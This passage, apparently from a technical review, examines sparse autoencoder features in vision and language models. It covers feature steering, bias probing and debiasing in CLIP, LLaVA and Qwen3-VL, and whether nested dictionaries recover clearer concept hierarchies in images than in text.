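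Edits need controls because other methods can also supply directions. Clamping a random feature at the same strength shows whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. Adding the text embedding of the concept's name instead shows whether the SAE was necessary, and repeating the edit with a flat SAE shows whether nesting helped.

Nesting could help most for removing a general concept. In the earlier rooster example, the embedding is $b + r$, and without absorption, switching off the "bird" feature leaves only $r$. With absorption, the "bird" feature doesn't activate on roosters, so switching it off doesn't change the embedding, and removing the concept would require finding and switching off the features for every kind of bird. A nested dictionary should avoid this problem, but none of the studies below tested that.

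### A German police car

Zaigrajew and colleagues tried the operation on image search, using their nested-sparsity SAE with 6,144 features. They searched ImageNet's validation set with a photograph of an Irish police vehicle, raised the activation of the "germany" feature from 0.3 to 20 and then to 30, decoded, and searched again. The original photograph was still the best match, but the second-best changed from a British police vehicle to a German one. (The paper calls the earlier second match Irish at one point and British elsewhere.) The distance between the query and the original photograph grew with the size of the edit.

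These are very large edits. Before training, the researchers scale the embeddings to an average length of $\sqrt{768}$, or about 27.7, and each feature's direction has length 1, so raising "germany" to 30 adds a vector longer than the average embedding. If that vector is perpendicular to the original embedding, the cosine similarity between the edited and original embeddings is about 0.82 at an activation of 20 and 0.68 at 30. Such high activations hardly ever occur naturally. Even values above 15 appeared only 21 times in the validation set of 50,000 images.

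The change in ranking is easy to work out if the search uses cosine similarity. Ignoring the small reconstruction error, a candidate image with embedding $y$, scaled to length 1, gets a score proportional to

$$x \cdot y + \Delta\,(d_k \cdot y)$$

where $\Delta$ is the increase in activation. Each candidate thus gets a bonus that depends on how far its embedding points in the "germany" direction, and the German police vehicle's bonus was large enough to overtake the British one. The calculation doesn't involve the levels of the SAE at all. It needs a good direction for Germany, and a flat SAE or CLIP's text encoder might provide one as well.

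Zaigrajew and colleagues didn't compare the edit with either alternative, or with raising an unrelated feature. They also showed only one query, so the experiment shows that a feature can redirect a search, but not how reliably.

The SAE also has two uses in search that don't require editing. One is to list the strongest concepts in the query and its neighbours, which helps explain why the images match. The other is to search by feature activations instead of embeddings, using the Manhattan distance (the sum of the absolute differences). In the paper's example, the best match stayed the same, and the second-best became a picture of the same type of vehicle from a different angle.

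### Pencils in every patch

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* applies feature editing to LLaVA-1.5, in which a CLIP image encoder passes its patch vectors to a language model. The researchers trained a nested dictionary with an expansion factor of 64 on patch vectors from layer 22 of the encoder, taking two at random from each ImageNet image. They then inserted the dictionary between the encoder and the unmodified language model. To steer LLaVA, they clamped one feature to the same value at every position in the image and left all other activations unchanged.

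In one example, LLaVA received a plain white image and a request for a short love poem. Without steering, the poem was about love and mentioned the colour white. As the "pencil" feature was raised, the poem first took on attributes of pencils and eventually was only about pencils. Features for polka dots, shipwrecks and rainbows had a similar effect on made-up titles of scientific articles.

Negative feature values suppressed concepts in LLaVA's descriptions. As the researchers lowered the "knife" feature for a photograph of a cutting board with knives and strawberries, LLaVA first called the knives wooden utensils and then stopped mentioning them, while still describing the board and the strawberries. In a photograph of a laptop and a pencil holder, the laptop first became a computer monitor and then disappeared from the description. Activations in this SAE are never negative in normal use,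 so a negative value not only switches a feature off but also subtracts its direction from the patches, including those where the feature was inactive.

For a larger test, the researchers asked LLaVA to name, in exactly one word, what was in the image, and clamped one feature at a time to 100. They measured how similar each answer was, in CLIP's embedding space, to the 16 images that activate the feature most. With the white image and the first 1,000 features, the average similarity rose from 0.212 to 0.259. With 1,000 ImageNet photographs and the first 10 features, it rose from 0.211 to 0.263.

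For comparison, ImageNet images had an average similarity of 0.283 with the names of their own classes (the upper bound) and 0.185 with randomly chosen class names (the lower bound). Steering raised the white image's score by 0.047, which is 22 per cent of the unsteered score. The paper describes its 22 per cent as relative to the range between the two bounds, but the gain is about 48 per cent of that range. Steering closed about two-thirds of the gap between the unsteered score and the upper bound.

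The lower bound also helps to rule out the possibility that clamping any feature to 100 simply makes LLaVA name some object instead of describing a blank picture. The name of a random object should score about 0.185, and the steered answers scored well above that, so the features seem to push LLaVA towards their own concepts. Comparing each answer with the top images of a different feature would test this more directly and require no new runs of the model.

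The experiment doesn't test whether hierarchy helps, because the researchers steered only a nested dictionary, and probably only features from its first group. If they numbered the features in dictionary order, the first 1,000 all belong to that group, which contains several thousand. The group is supposed to hold the most general concepts, but it would also include the "pencil" feature, which is number 39. Steering features from all four groups could show whether early features produce broad concepts. It could also reveal early features that mix a general concept with common special cases, for example if clamping an "animal" feature made LLaVA talk about dogs.

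### Steering a whole group

Zhao and colleagues made the only direct comparison between steering one feature and steering a group. Their SAE++ groups lower-level features under upper-level ones according to how similar their directions are. They picked ten upper-level features at random and tested each on 100 COCO images, for 1,000 trials. In each trial, they edited vectors in the vision encoder of Qwen3-VL, a multimodal model with four billion parameters, and asked the model to describe the image in one short sentence.

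They inserted a concept by clamping every feature in its group to three times the group's average activation on its ten strongest training images, and suppressed a concept by using the negative of that value. They tested suppression only on images whose unsteered caption mentioned the concept. Four AI models judged whether each caption expressed the concept, and the table gives the average success rates.

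| What was steered | Insertion, % | Suppression, % |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.6 | 0.0 |
| One random feature | 11.1 | 12.4 |
| Matched group from a Matryoshka SAE | 40.9 | 23.6 |
| Best single feature from the SAE++ group | 59.9 | 34.1 |
| Whole SAE++ group | 71.0 | 40.1 |

Editing random features hardly increased insertion, so the large insertion effects of the other edits are not just the result of disturbing the model. But clamping a random feature suppressed the concept in about one caption in eight, and some of this suppression may come from the reconstruction error alone. The true suppression effect of a whole SAE++ group is therefore probably closer to 28 percentage points than to 40.

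Steering the whole group worked better than steering the best single feature, by 11 points for insertion and 6 for suppression. The difference was statistically significant across the ten concepts, based on the judgements of one of the four models. However, the group edit is also stronger. If a group contains four features with almost the same direction, clamping all four to $c$ is nearly the same as clamping one of them to $4c$. Even if the four directions are perpendicular, the combined edit is twice as long as the edit to one. SAE++ may produce many near-duplicates, so its groups may work better just because their edits are larger. Comparing the group edit with an equally strong single-feature edit would test this.

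The random control has the same problem, since Zhao and colleagues clamped one random feature rather than a random group of the same size. A large enough random group might do more damage and so suppress more concepts.

The comparison with the Matryoshka SAE is harder to interpret. A nested dictionary has no parent–child groups, so Zhao and colleagues built one for each concept from the features with the highest average activation on the concept's training images, using as many features as the SAE++ group had. This method could select features that activate strongly on almost every image and have little to do with the concept. All ten concepts also came from SAE++, which may have given it an advantage. The Matryoshka groups did worse than even a single SAE++ feature, so how the groups were organised can't be the main reason for the difference. The quality of the features, the matching of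 features to concepts and the strength of the edits could all have contributed.

To check for side effects, Zhao and colleagues chose 20 unrelated concepts and counted how often steering made one of them appear in or disappear from a caption. This happened in at most 0.5 per cent of cases for every method. But the unrelated concepts were rare in the original captions, so few could disappear. The test also doesn't show whether the captions still described the rest of the image. A caption that mentioned only tables would count as a successful insertion of "table" even if it had nothing to do with the photograph.

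### Beards, glasses and blonde hair

Zaigrajew and colleagues also used their features to look for bias in a classifier. They trained a single-layer classifier on CLIP embeddings from CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, to label each person as female or male, and it reached an F1 score of about 0.99. They then compared its predictions with the activations of six features: "bearded", "blondes", "glasses", "black", "hair" and "ginger". "Bearded" was associated with a male prediction, "blondes" with a female one, and "glasses" modestly with a male one. They didn't highlight an association for the other three.

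These statistics mostly describe the photographs. The classifier is almost always right, so any feature that is more common among men in CelebA will also be more common among the people it labels male. This would be true even if the classifier ignored the feature and relied on the shape of the face.

To find out what the classifier uses, Zaigrajew and colleagues took a photograph of a woman, raised the activation of the "bearded", "glasses" or "blondes" feature, decoded the result into a CLIP embedding and ran the classifier on it. Raising "bearded" or "glasses" pushed the prediction towards male, and raising "blondes" pushed it towards female. An example with a man gave similar results. The predicted probabilities levelled off as the activations rose, and the researchers suggest that these plateaus help to measure how strong each association is.

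However, the plateaus may say little about strength. Assuming the usual logistic output, a single-layer classifier computes

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(w \cdot x + b))}$$

where $w$ and $b$ are learned. Raising feature $k$ by $\Delta$ adds $\Delta\,(w \cdot d_k)$ to $w \cdot x$. The table shows what happens to a photograph that starts with a 98 per cent probability of being female, for two made-up features that are both associated with men.

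| Increase in activation | Strong association, $w \cdot d_k = -0.3$ | Weak association, $w \cdot d_k = -0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 30 | 0.01 | 0.73 |
| 60 | 0.00 | 0.12 |

Both curves end at zero, but the weak one takes longer to get there. If the program scales the edited embedding back to a fixed length before classifying it, the curve can instead level off at an intermediate value. This value is the same for every photograph because the embedding points more and more in the direction $d_k$. In either case, the useful quantity is $w \cdot d_k$. One could compute it for all 6,144 features without editing any photographs, and see whether the value for "glasses" is unusually large or typical of a random feature.

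Extreme edits are also a problem because an activation of 20 or 30, as in the search example, creates an embedding that no real photograph would produce. The response shows how the classifier extrapolates to such embeddings, but the activation for real people with glasses may be too small to ever change its answer. CelebA also has labels for glasses and blonde hair, so a more practical test would be to check whether the classifier makes more mistakes on women with glasses and on blonde men. Another option is to change the photograph itself with an image generator, as Klotz and colleagues did when they tested features, and run the classifier on both versions.

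Even a large effect would not prove that the classifier uses hair colour. If most blonde people in the SAE's training images were women, the "blondes" direction could include part of the direction for women. Raising it would then also make the embedding more female. An, Jang and colleagues found this kind of mixture in an SAE trained on CelebA, where a feature they had selected for "female" also responded to hairstyle (*Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, 2026).

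The influence of beards may not be a harmful bias, since a beard is real evidence about whether someone is a man. Glasses and blonde hair are better examples of attributes that a classifier shouldn't rely on.

### Debiasing with random features as a control

An and colleagues include two of the missing controls in their study, which uses Matryoshka SAEs to reduce bias. A CLIP search for "a photo of a CEO", for example, may return mostly men. They trained SAEs with an expansion factor of 8 on the outputs of CLIP's encoders, using photographs of faces for the image encoder and captions for the text encoder. Their formula could describe more than one kind of Matryoshka SAE, but the settings they list describe a nested dictionary with four groups and 20 active features.

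Training the SAE requires no demographic labels, but finding the relevant features does. The candidates for each demographic group were features active on at least 90 per cent of its members but on less than 90 per cent of every other group. The candidate with the highest average activation was chosen. This rule doesn't guarantee that the feature is specific to the group, because one that fired on 91 per cent of women and 89 per cent of men would qualify as female.

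They set the chosen features to zero, decoded, and mixed the result with the original embedding:

$$x' = \alpha\,\hat{x}_{\text{edited}} + (1 - \alpha)\,x$$

In most experiments, $\alpha$ was 0.6. To measure bias, they searched a collection of faces with equal numbers of men and women, and computed the Max Skew of the first 1,000 results. Max Skew is usually defined as the natural logarithm of the ratio of the most over-represented group's share to its fair share. The figures below are multiplied by 100, so 33.5 means that about 70 per cent of the results show one gender, and 16.2 means about 59 per cent.

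| Method (CLIP ViT-B/16) | Adjectives | Occupations | Activities | Stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 21.9 | 33.5 | 19.8 | 32.5 |
| Text-direction projection | 15.4 | 37.4 | 15.0 | 52.0 |
| SAE on the image encoder | 14.2 | 21.5 | 20.0 | 18.3 |
| SAE on the text encoder | 7.1 | 16.2 | 14.2 | 8.1 |

The second row gives results for projection, a method that removes biased directions from the text embeddings without an SAE. The SAE on the text encoder did better on all four types of query, though only slightly on activities. An and colleagues seem to have taken the projection figures from earlier work instead of rerunning the method. Two other methods without SAEs did better than the SAE method on occupations and activities.

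The random control is less favourable. For the image encoder, they compared switching off the selected features with switching off random ones.

| Skew measured | Random features off, $\alpha = 1$ | Matching features off, $\alpha = 1$ | Random features off, $\alpha = 0.6$ | Matching features off, $\alpha = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 10.6 | 10.5 | 14.1 | 13.9 |
| Age | 90.1 | 72.7 | 95.8 | 83.2 |
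| Race | 57.6 | 43.5 | 61.0 | 55.8 |

The age and race features clearly matter, but the gender features make almost no difference, even though gender skew was 18.8 without an SAE. Nearly all of the improvement comes from replacing the embedding with its reconstruction, whichever features are switched off. Switching off the age features reduced gender skew more than switching off the gender features did, to 9.2 with $\alpha = 1$. An and colleagues explain that age and gender are correlated in their data and that 40 per cent of their age features lean towards one gender.

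A poor reconstruction may look like debiasing because the collection of faces contains equal numbers of men and women. A search engine that returned random faces would have a gender skew near zero, so anything that makes the embeddings less informative can reduce skew. With $\alpha = 1$, CLIP's accuracy on a simple ten-class classification test fell from 99.5 to 59.1 per cent. With $\alpha = 0.6$ it was still 97.5 per cent, so mixing in the original embedding prevents most of the loss.

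The results for the text encoder are more convincing. With $\alpha = 0.6$, skew fell from 16.7 to 7.1 while accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.5 per cent. At $\alpha = 1$, skew rose again to 13.2, so the best setting kept part of the original embedding. An and colleagues also report that the gender features affected gender skew but hardly changed age skew.

The edits leave information about gender in the image embeddings. A classifier could predict gender with 95.9 per cent accuracy from the original embeddings, 95.2 per cent from the mixed ones and 92.7 per cent from the edited reconstructions. The method may give more balanced search results, but a system trained on the edited embeddings could still learn to discriminate.

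An and colleagues also edited the image encoders of two multimodal models, LLaVA and InternVL2. They asked LLaVA yes-or-no questions about pictures of people, such as whether a person had a certain skill. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the share of questions on which its answers differed significantly by gender fell from 0.62 to 0.50, without a loss on a general benchmark. For InternVL2, they report a reduction of 40 to 50 per cent. They don't give a random control for either model, so reconstruction error could account for part of these gains too.

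When An and colleagues set all of InternVL2's gender features to negative values, its perception score fell from 1,647 to 524 and its reasoning score from 537 to 224, even with $\alpha = 0.2$. LLaVA's accurate descriptions of strawberries and pencil holders under negative clamping therefore don't show that negative values are safe in general. However, An and colleagues edited many features at once, while the LLaVA examples changed only one.

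The third control, a flat SAE, is still missing from this study. But *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows that a flat SAE can also work well, and that the usual method of editing may be part of the problem. The researchers trained a flat SAE with 16,384 features on CLIP embeddings of about 37 million images. They compared the standard approach of switching features off and decoding with a method that skips the reconstruction and projects the chosen directions out of the original embedding. For a direction $u$ of length 1, projection gives

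$$x' = x - (x \cdot u)\,u$$

Projection reduced the measure of bias 3.2 times as effectively and preserved more of CLIP's performance. It also removes everything that points along $u$, regardless of which features contributed it. In the rooster example, projecting out the bird direction would work even if the "rooster" feature had absorbed it. A hierarchical SAE may therefore matter less for debiasing by projection than for debiasing by switching off features.

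They also report that choosing features by their CLIP similarity to words failed to find the relevant ones. Zaigrajew and colleagues chose the features "bearded", "glasses" and "blondes" in much the same way. A feature that matches a word well may not be the one that most affects a classifier, so a bias analysis limited to named features could miss the main cause of the bias.

Flat SAEs can also steer image generators. *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) applies one to the CLIP text encoder in Stable Diffusion. The researchers trained the SAE on short biographies labelled by gender and profession, found a gender direction in its activations, and moved prompts about professions towards a neutral point along that direction.

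Debiasing doesn't always require features or named concepts. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) observes that when two images from different classes have very similar embeddings, they usually share a biased attribute, such as a background. Its method learns to separate these pairs while keeping images of the same class together, without identifying the attribute. On frozen encoders, it did better than the other methods tested. On a benchmark with several biases at once, methods that relied on a language model to specify the biases did worse than a linear classifier with no debiasing. However, the method can't show which attribute it has corrected for, whereas a well-named SAE feature could.

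## Is multi-scale structure clearer in vision than in language?

Nobody seems to have tested under comparable conditions whether SAEs find clearer concept hierarchies in vision models than in language models, and existing results give little reason to think they do. The best evidence that nested dictionaries preserve general features comes from language models, although this may be because researchers have tested them more thoroughly there.

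To test the claim, we can train the same kind of SAE on vectors from a vision model and from a language model, then compare each SAE's features with a tree of concepts, such as the species tree. Multi-scale structure is clearer in vision if the vision SAE has matching features for more of the tree's groups, both general and specific, and if its general features miss fewer members of their groups. A difference could also arise before the SAE is applied, because one model's vectors may contain less information about the tree. A linear classifier trained directly on the vectors would reveal that.

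### Reasons to expect a difference

A photograph of a corgi is also a photograph of a dog and of an animal, and the encoder receives all three levels at once, whereas text can leave some out. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) found a clear example in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, where they trained flat TopK SAEs on pooled text embeddings and looked for features that match a city's continent. They could test for such features when the inputs had the form "what continent is [city] in", but without the question, no SAE of any size reliably detected the continent.

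However, the same property of images could make general features harder to learn. Text can mention a dog without describing it, while a photograph of a dog shows a particular build and coat. Even if an SAE's dictionary has a feature for every kind of dog, it still needs a general one to represent the bare word "dog". No photograph requires the general feature alone, so a flat SAE trained on images loses little by dropping it. Nesting is meant to solve this problem, so the argument applies mainly to flat SAEs.

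Image data sets such as ImageNet and iNaturalist also come with taxonomies. These make hierarchies easier to test in vision, but they don't make them clearer. ImageNet's taxonomy also comes from WordNet, which is a database of words.

Another argument is that a pooled image embedding summarises a whole scene, while a language model's activation at the word "corgi" mainly helps to predict the next word, so it may contain a lot of information about grammar and likely continuations. This difference is real, but it is between pooled vectors and token vectors rather than between vision and language. Text embeddings are also pooled, and an image's patch vectors are not.

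The best argument that multi-scale structure is clearer in vision may be that related things often look alike. According to *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, even an untrained image encoder produces roughly the right geometry for a hierarchy, but an untrained text encoder doesn't. An SAE might therefore find a clearer hierarchy in images even if the vision model hasn't learned more about that hierarchy than the language model has.

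Language has the advantage of explicit words for categories, such as "mammal" and "furniture", while nothing in a photograph corresponds to these categories as directly. CLIP benefits from these words too, because it learned from captions. It probably groups swimming pools with billiard tables because of the English word "pool", and SAEs that Zaigrajew and colleagues trained only on captions also reconstructed image embeddings well. A clear hierarchy in CLIP could therefore come partly from language.

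### What nested dictionaries do on language models

Bussmann and colleagues trained their nested dictionaries on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using 500 million tokens of text. The nested dictionary with 40 active features per token had far less absorption than a flat BatchTopK SAE. It also needed only one feature, on average, to represent a word's first letter, while the flat SAE spread this information over three. The nested dictionary explained 70 per cent of the variance, compared with 72 per cent for the flat SAE.

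The improvement extended beyond spelling. On 35 yes-or-no tasks about professions, sentiment, programming languages and similar subjects, classifiers using the most relevant nested features beat those using BatchTopK features at every sparsity level. The researchers also switched off the features for one concept and checked whether classifiers for other concepts kept working. Nested dictionaries did better on this test than the six other kinds of SAE in the comparison.

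In a small four-layer model trained on children's stories, a flat SAE with 300 features had one that fired on "she", "her", "girl" and female names. In a flat SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own feature. A nested dictionary of about 25,000 features had separate features for "Lily" and "Sue" but kept a general feature that still fired on both names. This convincingly illustrates parent and child features coexisting, but it is a single example that the researchers selected.

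On models trained only to play chess or Othello, nested dictionaries did about as well as other SAEs when few features were active, and somewhat worse on the chess model when 150 or more were active. Bussmann and colleagues point out that 150 is a large number of active features for the chess model, whose vectors have only 512 dimensions. CLIP's embeddings also have only 512 or 768 dimensions, compared with 2,304 in Gemma-2-2B.

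Short vectors can't fully explain the weaker results on CLIP. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) trained nested dictionaries with 32 to 80 active features on GPT-2 Small, whose vectors have 768 dimensions. Absorption and splitting were still much lower than with a flat TopK SAE.

### Do the parents belong to their children?

Cao and colleagues also asked whether the parents and children in these dictionaries are related in meaning. The usual check is whether the parent fires whenever the child does, but unrelated features can pass it. Some features fire on a large share of all tokens, so they look like parents of almost everything. A feature can also fire very weakly on unrelated words. One for times of day and weekdays was weakly active on words such as "Republican" and "Democrat", so a feature for political words passed as its child. Cao and colleagues found a similar false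 child in a nested dictionary, where the parent fired in 98 per cent of the child's cases.

They proposed a stricter test. For each child feature, they trained a linear classifier to recognise the tokens on which the child fires, and took the classifier's weights as the true direction of the child's concept. They counted a pair as valid if the parent and child were both among the five features closest to that direction. In the rooster example, the true direction would be $b + r$, and "bird" ($b$) and a clean "rooster" feature ($r$) would each have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with it. A politics feature and a weekday feature would not both be close to the direction for politics.

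Nested dictionaries had substantially fewer valid parent-child pairs than Tree SAE, a new design in which each child can fire only if its assigned parent does. The comparison is biased towards Tree SAE, because its training loss pushes parents and children towards satisfying the test. Even so, the result shows that low absorption doesn't guarantee a meaningful tree.

The finding also matters for vision, where Wittenmayer and colleagues and Grandien and colleagues build their graphs from features that activate together. Grandien and colleagues remove features with hundreds of children, which should eliminate most of those that fire on everything. But their method counts a parent as active however weakly it fires, so false children like the political one could remain. Training the same classifiers on CLIP embeddings would show how many remain.

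### General features in flat SAEs

Peng and colleagues suggest that nesting may be unnecessary if a flat SAE is large enough and has enough active features. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on about 90 million embedded texts, using two embedding models. For one of these models, the table follows the feature that best matches words beginning with "a" and gives the share of words with each two-letter beginning that activate it.

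| Features in SAE | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

At 2,048 features, other features now cover most of the words in "ab-", "ap-" and "as-". At 131,072, the general feature is back, and each of the four beginnings also has its own feature. The largest SAE had 128 active features per text instead of 32, which seems to explain the recovery, since the dip disappeared when the researchers gave the smaller SAEs 128 too.

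They ran another test on the names of 123,495 species, which is the closest language counterpart to the iNaturalist experiment on CLIP. For every group with at least 100 species, from kingdoms down to genera, they chose the best-matching feature on half of the species and tested it on the rest. Average F1 scores at every rank were highest in the two largest SAEs. By contrast, features in the iNaturalist experiment followed the ranks only weakly. But unlike a photograph, a name can include a label for the group. The first word of a scientific name is the genus, and an English name may end in "frog" or "oak".

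Studies using WordNet have found some evidence of multi-scale structure in both vision and language models. Olson and colleagues found 479 features in flat SAEs on DINOv2 that covered a WordNet group almost completely. Zhang and colleagues compared how well flat SAEs on the language model Pythia-160m represent the members of WordNet families, each made up of a parent and its children. The differences between families followed the pattern predicted by their theory, even on held-out families, and randomly assembled families didn't show this pattern. However, adding a parent's direction to the model's activations raised the probability of the parent's name no more than adding a child's direction did. The SAEs may therefore have captured each family's general topic without learning a distinct feature for the parent.

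Matching pursuit also behaves similarly in language and vision. On GPT-2 Small, it had the best reconstruction but more absorption and splitting than even the flat TopK SAE. On CLIP, it had the lowest error but an empty parent–child graph. Together with the similar trends that Grandien and colleagues found across image encoders, this suggests that the SAE's design matters more than whether the model processes images or text.

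Nested dictionaries are the exception. In language, they clearly beat flat SAEs at preserving general features. On images, however, Klotz and colleagues found that they matched human labels no better than flat SAEs, and Grandien and colleagues found that they gave a smaller graph.

### Regions instead of directions

Vision may pose a deeper obstacle. All the methods so far assume that a concept is a direction and that an embedding is a sum of a few such directions. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, concluded that this is only partly true of DINOv2. They trained a flat SAE with 32,000 features, eight of them active per vector, on all 261 vectors the model computes per image for 1.4 million ImageNet images. The SAE explained more than 88 per cent of the variance, so a sparse description captures a lot.

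But the learned directions overlapped more than would be expected if each stood for an independent concept, and the overlap grew during training. Within one image, the vectors also formed a smooth, connected cloud with few dimensions, even after the researchers removed the part that encodes position. They describe the representation as partly dense, meaning it is more than a sum of a few separate concepts.

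They propose instead that a vector combines positions in several bounded regions. The corners of each region are archetypes, or typical examples. One region might have animals as its corners, another colours and a third textures. A patch of fur could lie near "rabbit" in the first, "brown" in the second and "fluffy" in the third. On this view, a concept is an area near some archetypes rather than a direction that extends without limit.

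To see what this would mean for a hierarchy, take an animal region with three corners, "rabbit", "dog" and "cat", whose vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. Any point in the region is a mixture

$$x = w_1\,\text{rabbit} + w_2\,\text{dog} + w_3\,\text{cat}, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \quad w_1 + w_2 + w_3 = 1$$

The direction rabbit + dog + cat, scaled to length 1, has the same dot product of about 0.58 with every such point, so a nested dictionary could learn it as an "animal" feature that is always active at the same strength. After subtracting that feature, what remains of each corner points away from the other two, with a cosine similarity of −0.5 between any two. The dictionary would look like one parent with three children whose directions have negative cosine similarity with each other, as some trained nested dictionaries do.

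In this example the parent is real because it indicates that the animal region is in use. It is less clear that intermediate levels are real. "Mammal" would be the part of a larger region between the mammal archetypes, and a dictionary might divide that part in many equally good ways. A single animal halfway between two archetypes would activate two children. Strong steering would also push an embedding out of the region.

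Fel and colleagues found that some features useful for classification fire everywhere except on the object itself, and current methods could miss these too. A rabbit feature of this kind shares no patches with a feature for animals, so a graph based on shared patches wouldn't connect them.

But the overlap between directions could also come from absorption. In the SAEs of Peng and colleagues, the typical cosine similarity between features for words beginning with "a" fell from 0.144 in the SAE with 32,768 features and 64 active to 0.008 in the one with 131,072 features and 128 active. Fel and colleagues allowed only eight active features, so one could check whether the overlap in DINOv2 also shrinks when more are allowed. Peng and colleagues add that separate directions can produce smooth clouds if their activations are correlated. Until someone runs a similar analysis on language models,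 the dense structure isn't evidence of a difference between vision and language either.

### Why the results can't be compared

The main studies differ in almost everything that could affect a hierarchy.

| Study | Vectors | Features | Active per vector | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bussmann and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, tokens | 65,536 | 20–320 | Absorption of first letters |
| Cao and colleagues | GPT-2 Small, tokens | 24,576 | 32–80 | Absorption, valid pairs |
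| Peng and colleagues | Text, pooled | 512–131,072 | 32–128 | Match with labelled trees |
| Zaigrajew and colleagues | CLIP, pooled | 6,144–24,576 | About 1,050–1,790 | Recovery from strongest features |
| Grandien and colleagues | CLIP and DINOv2, pooled | 6,144 | 64 | Parents and children firing together |
| Wittenmayer and colleagues | CLIP, patches | 8,192 | 12 | Ratings of linked pairs |

(The figures for Zaigrajew and colleagues are for reverse weighting without TopK.) The number of active features is also hard to compare between vectors with different numbers of dimensions. Forty active features equal under 2 per cent of the number of dimensions in Gemma-2-2B, while 64 equal about 8 per cent of the number in CLIP.

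Several of the metrics don't transfer easily between images and text. The standard absorption test relies on spelling, which has no counterpart in photographs. The monosemanticity score, and the measures of abstractness and sibling similarity that Grandien and colleagues use, need an encoder to measure how similar two inputs are. Applying them to text would require a text encoder, which would have its own typical similarity values. Grandien and colleagues' other four scores use only feature activations, so researchers could apply them to text unchanged.

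The training data matter as well. Peng and colleagues prove, for an idealised SAE with $m$ features, that it recovers a concept $i$ if

$$p_i \ge C\, T(m)$$

where $p_i$ is the share of inputs that contain the concept, $T(m)$ is the sum of these shares for all concepts beyond the $m$ most common, and $C$ is a constant. For families of one parent and two children, a similar result holds if the parent is common enough. An SAE trained on ImageNet, with its 100 or more dog breeds, is therefore more likely to learn "dog" than one trained on ordinary photographs. If "dog" is rarer in the text used for a language model, the comparison partly measures the data sets.

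### The closest existing comparison

In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) remove several of these differences by training one flat SAE on both image patches and text tokens inside the multimodal model Qwen2.5-VL. At layer 15, the average monosemanticity score was 0.492 for images and 0.869 for text. They conclude that single-concept features are inherently harder to learn in vision.

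The large gap between the text and image scores might not mean that image features are less coherent. Text could score higher because any two texts are more similar to begin with, and this baseline similarity differs a great deal even between CLIP and DINOv2. General features also score lower than specific ones, so the image features could be more general. Looking for parent and child features would help to tell these explanations apart, but Liao and colleagues didn't do this.

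They did find that part of the problem is treating image patches like words. A word is already a unit, but an object covers many patches. One feature for a park bench, for example, also fired on grass. When they added a penalty that encourages features to fire throughout one region of the image and not in others, the average overlap between features and matching regions rose from 0.516 to 0.594. Monosemanticity also improved slightly for text, although the penalty applied only to image patches.

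### An experiment that would decide the question

A fair test could pair photographs from iNaturalist with captions and use the species tree to score the features learned from each. Every species should have the same number of pairs, so that the most photographed animals don't determine which features the SAE learns. Each photograph should have two captions, one that names the species and one that describes the plant or animal without naming it or any group it belongs to. Comparing results from the two sets of captions would show how much of the hierarchy in text comes from category words.

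CLIP ViT-L/14 is a convenient first model because its image and caption embeddings have the same number of dimensions. The researchers would train separate SAEs on the two, since *From Flat to Hierarchical* reports that standard SAEs trained on both together mostly learn features for one or the other. Both SAEs in a pair would have the same design, dictionary size and number of active features per input, and the researchers would train each design with several random seeds. Comparing flat and nested designs would show whether nesting helps one modality more than the other. The researchers should also try several dictionary sizes and sparsity levels, because general features can disappear at one setting and return at another.

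The scoring could follow Peng and colleagues, choosing the best feature for each group on half of the species and testing it on the other half. The researchers would also record how often a group's feature misses each of its subgroups, which measures absorption without using spelling. None of this requires an image encoder. A linear classifier trained on the same embeddings would provide a baseline, so that a poor SAE score isn't mistaken for information missing from the embeddings. A shuffled tree and encoders with random weights, both controls from earlier work, would also help.

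The claim would hold for CLIP if the image SAEs came closer to their classifiers than the caption SAEs did, especially for kingdoms, classes and orders. To find out whether it holds for vision more generally, the researchers would repeat the test with DINOv2 and a text-only embedding model. If the advantage appeared in CLIP but not in DINOv2, that would suggest that the captions caused it.

Researchers should run the same comparison on individual tokens and patches, and the SAEs for the language half already exist. According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), Google's public Gemma Scope 2 collection contains SAEs for the Gemma 3 language models, trained with a nested loss at widths of about 16,000 and 262,000 features and at several sparsity levels. The larger Gemma 3 models also accept images, so researchers could train matching SAEs on image patches at the same layers.
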